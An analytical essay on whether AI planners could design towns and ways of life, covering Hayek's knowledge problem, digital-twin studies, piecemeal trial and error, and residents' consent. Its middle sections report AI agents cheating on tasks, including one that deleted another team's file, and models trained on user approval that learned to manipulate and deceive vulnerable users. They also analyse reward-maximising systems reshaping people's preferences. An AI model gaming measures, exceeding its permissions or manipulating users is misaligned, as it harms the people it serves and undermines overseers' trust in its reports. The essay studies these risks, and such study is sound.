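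They also mention the reverse possibility, that if the knowledge held at headquarters becomes easy to copy, local managers can use it to take decisions that used to need a headquarters. They think large gains from coordination would still usually favour the centre. But this possibility deserves more weight for residents than for café managers. The residents of a street can consult a language model about drainage, structural engineering and planning law as easily as a ministry can. Hayek described this choice as one between planners trying to collect everybody's knowledge and giving people the extra knowledge they need to fit their own plans to everyone else's.

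### Asking people and simulating them

AI has made scattered knowledge easier to gather. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built an AI interviewer that spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories and their views on current issues, and improvised follow-up questions. Human interviewers would have needed more than 2,000 hours.

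The researchers then tested whether a language model could stand in for each person. They gave it what the person had said and asked it to predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey on subjects such as politics, religion and family. They first did this with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, and have since repeated it with Anthropic's much newer Claude Opus 5.5. The newer results were:

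| Source of the predicted answer | Share that matched the person's answer |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation given basic demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation given the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row matters because people don't always answer the same way twice, so no simulation could be expected to match them every time. *Synthetic Personalities (2026)* explains that researchers therefore often divide a simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency. By that measure the best simulation here scores about 92%, up from 86% with GPT-4o. Giving everybody the most common answer scores about 75%, so it is more informative to measure how much of the gap between the common answer and people's own consistency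 a simulation closes. Simulations based on the interview close half of it, and those based on both the interview and the survey close two-thirds. Those based on demographic facts close almost none, which is a serious problem for any planner who relies on a census to describe people.

The interviews didn't help predict how people behaved in games played for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulations were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the group's average for every person gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. The simulations acted more like the rational, self-interested people in economics textbooks than the participants did. The newer model improved survey accuracy by about four percentage points but was no better overall at the games.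 A planner that knows what people say about themselves may still misjudge what they will do, for instance whether they will share the upkeep of a common garden.

Later studies have examined more closely whether such simulations, often called digital twins, capture what is distinctive about a person. Twin-2K-500, a dataset from 2025, contains more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. Twins built from it predicted held-back answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of people's own consistency when they answered the same questions twice. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, used the same data to reconstruct 12 behavioural experiments and test whether the twins predicted which people would respond more or less than their group's average.

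The AI twins mostly couldn't predict how individuals differed from the average. The median correlation between people's departures from the average and their twins' was 0.028, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects what people choose, the twins showed the right overall effect at roughly the right size, but they predicted almost nothing about which people respond differently, with a correlation of 0.003.

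These results are compatible with the 71.7%, because a twin can get many answers right by giving the answer most people would give. The experiments were also a hard test, since many had no obvious connection with the information the twins had about each person. Wang and colleagues therefore tried an easier test of how far Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility, where a person's party is clearly relevant. The best of six models reached an average correlation of 0.222. Fuller descriptions of each person helped some models match the overall results and made others worse at it.

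*Large Language Models as Digital Twins (2026)* reached a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires. Most of the models it tested achieved a low average error by staying close to what is typical for the population. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only a partial one.

This is a problem for planning systems that consult simulated residents, as Intelli-Planner did. A planner could probably learn from a panel of twins that most people dislike a long commute, but the panel would be much less reliable for identifying which families would gladly accept one in exchange for a garden. The planner would again end up designing for the average resident, even after consulting a thousand simulated ones.

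A planner could ask the real families instead of simulating them. In an interview, they can easily explain most of what the planner needs to know, such as where their parents live or who can't manage stairs. Hayek's argument allows for this. He wrote that a person's special knowledge can be used only if the decisions that depend on it are left to that person "or are made with his active coöperation". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote the sentence without that clause, which makes Hayek's position look more absolute than it was. An AI system that keeps talking to residents while it plans is closer to cooperation than one that interviews them once and then consults simulations of them.

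### What people can't put into words

Polanyi argued that no amount of theory about motor cars could replace a driver's skill. Self-driving cars are consistent with his claim, because their developers trained them largely on examples instead of writing down a theory of driving. Machine learning can therefore copy some skills that no one can put into words, which makes tacit knowledge more transferable than Hayek's followers assumed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig similarly argue that AI can learn the habits of skilled employees from transcripts and eye-tracking.

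Cosmos Institute accepts the example of self-driving cars but thinks that social judgement is different in kind. It describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong while meeting a local business owner about extending a loan. She takes in his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he differs from last time all at once. She also knows the town, can steer the conversation, and will suffer if she gets it wrong. Cosmos Institute argues that more processing power wouldn't give a machine the understanding that lets her make sense of the meeting.

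It offers no comparison of loan decisions to support this, and loans are an awkward example because a bank could use repayment records to test whether the manager predicts default better than a model. She might not, just as doctors did worse than the statistical rule at diagnosing psychosis. A model might predict correctly without understanding the meeting as she does, and the bank would care mainly about the prediction.

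Cosmos Institute's stronger objection is that someone has to choose what the training data record. A bank might keep the transcript, the accounts and the outcome, but not the handshake or the pauses. Cameras and microphones could capture those too, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a good result. Cosmos Institute says a system can't judge the measure it was built to maximise or notice when its categories no longer fit the situation. This is too strong a claim about current language models, which can readily criticise the categories on a form. More plausibly, a model won't act on its criticism when its training rewards a high score.

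AI can probably acquire a tacit skill when it has many examples and a clear sign of success. It may in time replace even Scott's harbour pilot, because ships can record their routes and everybody agrees that running aground is a failure. Knowing when a quarrel between two families is about to split a village is harder to learn. Each village has few examples, the people involved would rather not be recorded, and they may not agree afterwards on whether things turned out well.

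### Predicting how a life will go

A planner that assigns a family a home, a school and a line of work has to judge what they want now and predict how their lives will turn out. In a working paper summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, Sunstein argues that AI will often get such predictions wrong, because a life depends on too many interacting causes for anyone to collect the data. Whether two people fall in love, for example, may depend on their childhoods and on that morning's weather.

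Sunstein's main evidence is the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams of researchers received years of data about a group of families and tried to predict six later outcomes that the organisers had held back. He says the entries did only slightly better than chance. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, which reanalysed the results, shows why the choice of baseline matters. In the training data, 6% of families were evicted, so a forecaster who knew nothing about any family could predict no evictions and be right about 94% of the time.

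The teams worked with survey data before today's language models existed, so newer systems might do better, though there are reasons to doubt they would do much better. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, held long interviews with 40 families from a study that had followed them for decades, to find out why their lives had been so hard to predict. They concluded that the sources of unpredictability in the families' stories may apply broadly. Even a better model would have no data on events that happen after the last interview.

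Sunstein accepts that AI may still give accurate ranges of probability, and for many planning decisions that is enough. A town can build enough small flats for couples who separate without knowing which couples they will be. Insurers work this way. Individual prediction matters when the planner commits a particular person to something, such as a trade at age twelve. Most people couldn't predict their own lives much better than AI can, so the difficulty supports letting residents and planners change course later more than it supports relying on human planners.

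### What nobody knows until people try it

A planner with perfect records of what everybody knows today would still lack the knowledge that people have yet to create. Cosmos Institute's example is the Walkman. Sony's market research consistently found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched one in 1979. People wanted it partly because it existed, so asking them beforehand would have produced the wrong answer, even in a two-hour interview with good follow-up questions.

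Cosmos Institute also borrows a story from the economist Israel Kirzner. A mother who can't soothe her teething child pays a salesman five dollars for a toy, then sees that it is just marbles in a clear container, which she could have made at home for less than a dollar. She already knew everything she needed to make it but had never thought to act on that knowledge, and Kirzner called what she lacked "alertness".

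Neither story shows that only people can do this. A language model could easily suggest that marbles in a jar would amuse a child, and an AI system could have proposed a Walkman. Morita was guessing too, and neither he nor an AI system could have found out whether the guess was right without putting the Walkman on sale. Hayek's argument still holds here in a narrower form, which is that an idea has to be tried, whoever thinks of it.

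He also thought that the trials should come from many people who disagree, because a single planner, however imaginative, tries only what it thinks is promising. The economist Acemoglu (2023) makes the related point that Hayek cared as much about creating information as about using it. An "AI socialism" that only processed existing data better would not address the part of Hayek's argument about creating information.

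Heng-fu Zou's *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* replies directly to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig along these lines. He grants that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, including logistics and coordination within large organisations. But he argues that prediction differs from discovery, and that a simulated price differs from a market price because nobody has gained or lost anything by it. He wants AI to help many separate people discover things and opposes giving any single body a monopoly over what society knows. This objection is strongest against a system that arranges a whole society, because a planner that lays out one district among many leaves most of the discovery to other people.

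*The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026), a statement of aims published in July by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, cites both Hayek and Polanyi. It accepts that AI can advance rapidly without people in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and nothing relevant is hidden. It argues that a shop or a kitchen is different because people there keep producing new know-how as they work. A central AI could capture that know-how at one moment, but its record would soon be out of date. The company concludes that AI must be as widely distributed as the knowledge it draws on, with each organisation continually adapting models to its own work.

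Thinking Machines sells tools for adapting models, so its conclusion suits its business. The argument is still reasonable, and a town is more like a kitchen than a chessboard. The argument's main example is Toyota, which put expert craftsmen back on the production line in 2014 so that they would keep learning things they could teach the machines. A planned town could also lose knowledge if people stopped doing the work themselves. If an AI system chose every crop for a generation, there might be no farmers left who could tell it that the soil had changed.

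When the women of Ahmedabad made the down payment on their new houses, they couldn't know how much they would miss the people they relied on. An AI planner today could warn the next group of women, because researchers recorded what happened to this one. It couldn't give such a warning about an arrangement that nobody has tried, and the more original its designs are, the more often it will have no such records to learn from.

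## Whether feedback corrects the design or changes the residents

If nobody can know how an arrangement will work until people live with it, a planner has to try things and fix what goes wrong. One explanation for the failure of planned settlements is that their planners did too little of this, and AI looks especially likely to do it better.

### The case for small steps

The philosopher Karl Popper made the classic argument for working this way in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). His utopian engineer designs an ideal society and rebuilds everything to match it. The piecemeal engineer instead looks for an urgent evil, changes one institution to reduce it, and sees what happens before going further. Popper's examples of piecemeal engineering included unemployment insurance and school reform. If such a reform goes wrong, it does limited damage and people can adjust it fairly easily.

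Popper thought utopian engineers would struggle to learn from their mistakes. Someone who changes a thousand things at once can't tell which of them caused the trouble. Rebuilding a society also upsets so many people that its rulers have to ignore many complaints, and they end up suppressing the reasonable ones too. Philosophy Now's *The Open Society Revisited* adds that the first solution anyone tries always turns out to have flaws, so planners who set out to redesign everything end up working piecemeal. Brasília's government did this when it gave services and legal title to settlements its plan had not included.

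An AI planner could take far more of these small steps than a ministry could. Suppose late-shift workers in a town complain that they can't get home. The planner finds twenty similar streets, picks ten at random, and gives them a late bus for six weeks. It compares how people on the two sets of streets got home, asks some of them to describe it in their own words, and then extends the bus or cancels it. A planner that revised its bus timetable weekly would make 208 revisions in four years, the intended length of one of Tanzania's regional village plans.

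This is a strong case, and it fits Scott's advice to planners. But officials in Tanzania could have avoided the worst mistakes without fast correction. If they had moved a few villages and waited for one harvest, they would have learned that some of the sites couldn't support a crop. They had the means to do this in 1973 and chose to hurry.

Popper also wanted the people and institutions of an open society to share the critical spirit of natural science, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. On that view, residents do some of the correcting themselves by arguing about what the town should try to achieve. A planner that adjusts the buses to raise a score automates only part of that correction.

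### Experiments on people who live there

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, doubted that planners could learn by trial and error. In "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (1973), they called planning problems "wicked", unlike the "tame" problems of chess or mathematics. A mathematician can abandon a failed proof without hurting anyone. But a city that builds a motorway to find out whether it helps has already demolished the houses in its path, and removing the road won't bring the old neighbours back. Rittel and Webber concluded that planners, unlike scientists, have "no right to be wrong", because every trial has lasting consequences for people and attempts to undo them create new problems.

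The motorway is an extreme case, since an AI planner would mostly adjust smaller things. But the planner can reverse even a small decision without undoing its effects on people who relied on it. If it cancels a late-night bus, a nurse who accepted a night job because of the bus loses that job. A school can drop a reading method that doesn't work, but the children who spent a year on it don't get the year back.

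Faster revision can make this worse. People sign leases, choose schools and take jobs assuming the town will stay roughly as it is. If the timetable may change every Monday, a late bus is much less useful to the nurse, however good this week's timetable is. A planner could promise to keep some things unchanged for five years, but it would give up some of the speed that made it attractive.

Many effects also take years to appear, and measuring more often doesn't speed them up, so a planner that revises constantly will learn mostly about the effects that appear quickly. If the Prussian foresters had measured timber yields every week, they would have seen encouraging results for decades. In Addis Ababa, a planner that acted on the three-year results might have abandoned neighbourhoods where people's social ties were about to recover.

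The planner could first test its ideas on simulated residents. That would screen out some bad ideas, but simulations are poor at identifying people who will respond unusually, and those may be the people a trial would hurt.

Rittel and Webber's argument is compatible with Popper's view, since he knew that reforms have consequences and wanted to keep them small. The argument is a reason to ask, before each trial, who will be harmed if it fails. A planner that runs thousands of trials a year needs to answer that question for each one.

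### When the measure stops working

To correct a design, a planner also needs some way to measure whether a change has helped. Officials could raise Tanzania's village count without improving anyone's life. The general problem is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control.

AI agents have the same weakness, to very different degrees. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. In a test on the tracker, the rate of cheating on ordinary tasks ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

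A town might ask its planner to shorten the clinic's waiting list, and the planner might do it by making appointments harder to book. The best current models would probably do this rarely, but a measure can mislead even when nobody cheats. Suppose 800 residents rate their town at 7 out of 10 and 200 rate it at 2, for an average of 6. If the 200 unhappy residents move away, the average rises to 7, although nobody who stayed is better off. The researchers in Ahmedabad avoided this mistake by tracing the women who had left the colony as well as those who stayed.

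An independent inspector could catch failures of this kind by visiting the clinic or calling the people who moved. The inspector's job is much harder if the planner has changed what residents want.

### When the residents change instead

Developers usually train an AI system to maximise a reward, a number for how good each outcome is. They normally assume that the people judging those outcomes will keep wanting the same things. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out what happens without that assumption.

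Their model gives a person a "cognitive state", written $\theta$, which covers everything that affects how the person judges what the system does, including tastes, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change this state. The same action can then get different scores depending on when the person judges it, and the designer has to decide which scores count. Two of the options, in simplified form, are

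$$\text{real-time total} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} R_{\theta_t}(a_t), \qquad \text{initial total} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} R_{\theta_1}(a_t)$$

where $a_t$ is what the system does in period $t$, $H$ is the number of periods it plans for, and $R_\theta$ is the score given by a person in state $\theta$. The real-time total lets people judge each moment as they are at that moment. The initial total judges everything by what they wanted at the start.

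Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose recommendation system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob would score the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. The real-time total adds up the scores Bob gives at each step. From the third step on, that total is higher if the system shows him the theories than if it doesn't, so a system that maximizes it converts him.

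Something similar could happen in a town without anyone lying to the residents. Suppose an AI planner manages the late buses, the opening hours of the public halls, and a home entertainment service. Each month residents rate their evenings out of 10, and the planner tries to maximize the total over a year. In January most of them like to go out to sing in a choir or play cards with friends.

The planner can serve these tastes. Halls and late buses are hard to run well, so residents give it a score of 6 each month, or 72 over the year. Or it can close the halls at eight, cut the late buses and put its effort into home entertainment. Residents grumble and give it 5 a month for three months. By April they have got used to staying in, and because the planner caters for that very well, they give it 9 a month for the rest of the year. The total is 15 + 81 = 96, which is more than 72, so the planner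 reshapes their tastes.

But the residents as they were in January would have scored those later evenings at only 3. If we assume that they would also have given the first three months a 5, the totals are:

| Who does the scoring | Serve present tastes | Reshape tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Residents as they are each month | 72 | 96 |
| Residents as they were in January | 72 | 42 |

This differs from gaming a measure, because the ratings are accurate. Residents do enjoy their evenings in December and would say so to an inspector who interviewed them. The planner only has to discover that one course of action leads to higher ratings, without any wish to manipulate anyone.

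The planner's choice depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. Over $n$ months, where $n$ is at least three, reshaping earns $15 + 9(n-3) = 9n - 12$ and serving earns $6n$. The two are equal at four months, and reshaping is ahead from the fifth. A planner that maximised each quarter's total separately would leave the halls open, because over three months reshaping earns 15 and serving earns 18. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple case in which a person has two possible states and can't go back after changing. If the system can earn a higher long-run average after the change than before it, it will always bring the change about, provided it plans far enough ahead.

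Planning over shorter periods doesn't reliably solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as an example of influence that gets clicks immediately but does its damage later, when users stop trusting the recommendations. A system that looks only one step ahead keeps choosing clickbait, while one that looks further ahead can account for the lost trust. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. If the town tries ten versions of a short-sighted planner and keeps the one with the best annual ratings, it may select a version that reshapes the residents, even though no version planned to do so.

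Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems resemble their model. Some recommendation systems learn to maximise clicks over time, and a person's clicks reflect whatever influence the system has had on them so far. The human raters who help train chatbots judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

### Whose values should judge

In the example of the halls, letting the January values decide would also have bad results. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, this rule would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues also imagine Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still approves of his unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot encourages them from then on. In a town, a planner that kept following newcomers' first impressions might permanently separate them from neighbours they would have come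 to like.

A system that follows people's original values can even make them miserable by their own standards. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that judged everything by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Judging by people's values at the end of the year is no better. The planner could then change those values however it likes, because only the people it has already changed would get to judge.

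Another option is to judge by the values people would have come to hold if the AI had left them alone. This makes some sense for a chatbot, which people can do without, but it is difficult to apply to a planned town. Somebody has to decide where the streets go and when the halls close, and any decision will affect what residents come to enjoy, so there may be no neutral town to compare with. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is hard to define in practice.

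Carroll and colleagues also propose a very cautious rule, under which the system may act only if every version of the person that could result would consider its behaviour at least as good as doing nothing. This rule would keep the halls open, because the January residents prefer 72 to 42. But it could also rule out teaching a child to read, if the child hates the lessons now and is grateful later. They compared eight rules in all and found that each one either permits influence people wouldn't want or forbids too much. They still have some hope, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose values count.

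The reading lessons show why changing what people want can't be wrong in general. Parents and teachers do it on purpose. People who move to a city often start to enjoy things they used to dislike, and friends pick up each other's interests. Popper saw such changes as an objection to utopian blueprints, because a plan that takes decades may reach its goal after people have stopped wanting it.

A good teacher and the planner in the example differ partly in how they change people. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their reasons by deceiving them. The planner made going out harder until people lost the habit. This was neither persuasion nor manipulation in Simon's sense, because the planner gave nobody a reason to prefer staying in and said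 nothing false.

Another difference is that the planner chose those tastes because they were easy to satisfy, whereas a good music teacher wants her pupils to hear more in a piece, even though this may make them harder to please.

A practical test is whether the change could still go ahead if people were told about it beforehand. A teacher can tell her class on the first day that she hopes they will learn to love difficult books. If the planner had announced in January that it would close the halls because people would soon stop missing them, residents would probably have objected loudly. But openness isn't enough. Tanzania taught its political lessons openly, and villagisation still left people less inclined to hold their leaders to account.

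### How much AI systems change people now

The town with the closed halls is invented, so how much it should worry anyone depends partly on how strongly real AI systems influence people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everybody else.

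In a town of 10,000 people, 2% would be 200 residents. An auditor who interviewed 50 people at random would have more than a one-in-three chance of meeting none of them ($0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$), and average satisfaction would look fine. But Williams and Carroll used simulated users to test what training on approval alone could produce. Their experiment shows that the incentive can be powerful, but not how often commercial systems behave this way.

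*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Another Claude model graded them, so that no researcher had to read private conversations without permission. It checked for signs that a conversation could lead someone to believe false things, to adopt value judgments that weren't really their own, or to act against their values. Sharma and colleagues call this "disempowerment potential". They don't count every lost skill, since someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars may have lost nothing that matters to them.

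Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might badly distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. Designing ways of life would mostly involve subjects like relationships and lifestyle. In some conversations, Claude wrote someone's romantic messages word for word and said how many hours to wait before sending them. Some people who sent such messages regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

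Sharma and colleagues studied a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs up more often than average. When the conversation showed that harm had actually occurred, users gave lower ratings than average if they had acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own, often because they had come to regret it. But they still gave higher ratings than average if they had adopted a false belief.

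Feedback worked when people could see that something had gone wrong, and failed when the system had changed how they saw things. This is probably the most useful result for anyone designing a planner. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. They used 360 artificial requests that invited Claude to take over someone's judgment. Choosing the answers this model scored highest made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. The scoring model didn't fix the problem, but it didn't reward such answers as strongly as users' thumbs-up ratings would suggest, so the failure of user feedback doesn't imply that developers' training makes the problem worse.

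The study also covers only one company's chatbot, relies on an imperfect automatic grader for several of its findings, and looks at conversations one at a time, so it can't follow a person over months. In the rated conversations, the problem became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude or its users had changed. Sharma and colleagues also cite two randomised trials of longer-term use, neither of which found a lasting benefit to well-being.

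Persuasion experiments track people's opinions more directly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI systems changed people's minds more than world championship debaters did, even when the debaters chose their own topics and stood to win £1,000. The AI systems also raised nearly three times as much real money for charity as professional canvassers. Their advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. Coached human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

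Everyday influence appears to be far weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had the ordinary chatbot followed by a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

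Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that experiments like Hackenburg's probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, agrees that AI is extremely persuasive in studies but finds no evidence that it has such effects outside them.

These results should lower anyone's estimate of how easily an AI adviser could change people's minds without their noticing. A chatbot probably could not gradually change the politics of the nurse who asks it where to live. But this is reassuring only if people can avoid the open conversation, and a planner with authority over a town could make it compulsory. For example, the planner could require an hour's interview every year from anyone who wanted to keep a subsidised flat. The 21 points would then be the more relevant figure.

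The planner in the invented town also changed people's habits without arguing with them, by changing the buses and the opening hours. An eight-week experiment on opinions about one economic policy can't show how much a changed environment would alter people's tastes over several years. But it does suggest that researchers studying AI planners should worry less about what the system says to residents and more about what it makes easy or difficult for them to do.

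A town could make such changes easier to notice. Before a trial begins, residents could record what they enjoy now and what they would regard as a failure, and somebody independent of the planner could interview them a year later. The record would have gaps, since the women of Ahmedabad might not have thought to list the neighbours they would miss. Residents may also have changed their minds for good reasons, so their old answers shouldn't automatically override their new ones. But if everyone rates their evenings at 9 and the choir has stopped meeting, the interviewer can at least ask why it stopped and whether they want it back.

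## Whether residents could understand, refuse and leave

An interviewer may find out that the choir has stopped meeting, but residents still need some way to bring it back. The villagers of the Ruvuma Development Association knew exactly what was wrong with the order to grow tobacco, but this didn't save them. If planned settlements failed because their residents were powerless, then residents of a town with an AI planner need to understand its plans well enough to object, be able to refuse them, and be able to move away if they lose the argument.

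### Two meanings of legibility

Scott Alexander noticed in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* that James Scott and Weyl use the word "legibility" in opposite directions. James Scott worries that planners can read people too easily, while Weyl worries that people can't understand the plans.

Alexander thinks high-modernist plans were easy to understand. Niemeyer could explain in one sentence that big apartment blocks on a grid of roads would make commutes short and traffic fast. The drawbacks were much harder to express, so the people who would live there could say only that the plan didn't feel right.

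An AI planner could make both kinds of legibility worse. Albert, Penney and colleagues argue in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) that machine learning gives institutions Scott's kind of legibility on a huge scale, and that the people it makes legible may have no way to opt out. One of their examples is Clearview AI, which gathered photographs from the internet so that its customers could identify people by their faces. To opt out, people had to send the company a picture of their government identification, which gave it more information about them.

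The plans could also become harder for residents to understand. An ujamaa village gave each family at most one or two acres. Any farmer could understand that rule and notice if a neighbour had three. Suppose an AI planner interviews all 250 households and gives each a plot to suit it. A woman asks why hers is smaller than the one next door. The answer depends on what the other 249 households said, and perhaps on her neighbour's illness or debts. The planner can explain its decision fully only by telling her about her neighbours' private lives. If it protects their privacy, she has to trust it. This conflict will arise more often as plans fit people's lives more closely.

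### Weyl's trade-off

Weyl describes a trade-off among three goals. Optimality is how well a design performs according to the designers' own model. Fidelity is how accurately that model describes the world. Legibility is how well outsiders can understand the design. The goals conflict because a design that fits a complicated world tends to become complicated itself. Everyone understands familiar institutions, but they fit the world badly.

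Weyl thinks technocrats care most about optimality, will often accept more fidelity, and mostly ignore legibility. He would give up some theoretical performance for a design that outsiders can follow. One of his examples contrasts property websites that simply post prices with the intricate auctions governments use to sell radio spectrum. He also insists that designers can't leave the explaining until afterwards, because by then a design may be too complicated to explain simply.

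Weyl made the same complaint in 2019 about a group founded by Joe Edelman, who later co-wrote the proposal for AI intermediaries that bargain on people's behalf. The group wanted to discover what people truly value and build systems to serve those values. Weyl found its vocabulary so obscure that he feared its members would become a sort of priesthood.

One reply is that AI can do the explaining. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues this for American government agencies, which already produce more material than citizens can follow. The Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to change one number in an air quality standard, and it had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble. Caputo proposes a chatbot that would tell each person how a planned rule affects them, citing the official record for each claim. It would then help them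 state their objections and evidence in terms the agency has to answer.

This would help with the difficulty Alexander describes. Someone who can say only that a plan doesn't feel right could talk it over with a patient assistant until she realised she would miss the street corner where she meets her friends. It also weakens Weyl's trade-off considerably, because a plan that nobody could understand alone may be clear with a good assistant's help.

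The trade-off remains, though. An explanation can be simple and false, and whoever runs the planner benefits from explanations that win people over, so residents would need to test them. Suppose the planner's explanation for the woman's small plot is that she asked to live near the clinic. An independent inspector could delete that request and run the planner again. If her plot stays the same size, the explanation was wrong.

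People also have to want the help. In 2025 the London borough of Camden gave a panel of residents an AI tool that answered questions about social care from a fixed set of trusted documents. Hardly anyone used it, according to Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026). Some residents said they didn't have time, while others found it unhelpful or didn't think to use it.

When a decision depends on values, such as how much privacy to give up for security, Caputo thinks AI should show who would gain and who would lose, and leave the choice to democratic institutions. Otherwise the system could make a moral choice look neutral. A planner that designed a whole way of life would face such choices constantly.

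### When the planner already knows the answer

Suppose an AI planner knows a town well enough to correctly predict that 850 of its 1,000 adults would vote to close the main street to cars. The planner closes the street without holding a vote. Whether the residents have consented depends on which kind of consent we mean.

Actual consent requires people to say yes, and nobody here did. In a vote, 850 residents would have consented. The other 150 would have had a fair chance to say no, which is worth having but isn't consent. Actual consent also covers only what people agreed to. If residents had voted to let the planner manage the streets, and its developer later replaced the underlying model, they would have a planner they had never voted for. For the equivalent problem in government, Caputo proposes that an agency go through a new public process if an update to an AI system amounts to changing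 the rule it applies.

Tacit consent means agreeing through conduct, usually by staying or keeping quiet. John Locke argued in 1689 that anyone who merely travels on a country's roads has tacitly accepted its laws. David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor peasant with no foreign language and no savings can't freely choose to leave his country. He compared this to claiming that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. In the town, six months without complaints would show tacit consent only if residents knew that the planner had made a choice, could object without much trouble, and had reason to think an objection might reopen the street. If the planner adjusted a hundred things a week, nobody would have time to object to them all, so it could learn very little from residents' silence.

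Hypothetical consent means that people would have agreed if asked. The town meets this test by assumption. Doctors rely on something similar when they operate on an unconscious patient. But the philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". A man who would have sold his painting for $100 on Monday hasn't sold it. The correct forecast shows that closing the street probably suits most people, which is a good reason to propose it but doesn't mean the planner had permission. Doctors can't ask an unconscious patient, but the planner could have asked the residents, and AI has made that very easy.

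Residents also can't tell whether the forecast was correct unless somebody asks them, so a town that stops voting because the forecasts are good will have no way to notice when they get worse. The forecast has to predict how people would vote before the street closes. If the planner predicts only that they will approve afterward, the closure itself may produce the approval, which would be a case of preference shift. A real vote also lets people do things a forecast doesn't, such as insisting that disabled drivers keep their access.

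Residents might still be glad not to vote on details such as benches. They could agree in advance to let the planner act on its forecasts in small matters that are easy to reverse, and keep the right to withdraw that permission. The planner would then have their actual consent to use forecasts in those matters.

### Asking people and doing it anyway

Asking is of little use if the answer changes nothing. In October 2026 Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, tried to explain why public agencies so often consult people about an AI system and then deploy it largely unchanged. They call their explanation the "legibility trap", using the word in Scott's sense:

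1. An agency can account only for the participation it has recorded.
2. It decides how to record participation before anyone speaks, for example by counting meetings or sorting comments under headings.
3. The objections that would restrict the agency most, such as a demand not to use the system at all, don't fit those headings.

If this is right, an agency can keep far better records and still lose the same objections.

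Pandey and Saxena studied 22 documents from three American cases. One case was Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which in 2016 began using an algorithm to score the risk that a child in a reported family was being mistreated. The county said community engagement had been a priority and listed six meetings. But the external stakeholders it named were mostly staff, service providers and advocacy groups, along with a judge. None of the documents mentions the families as participants. The official documents also don't discuss whether a family's poverty should count as a sign of risk, although other researchers had heard affected families question this.

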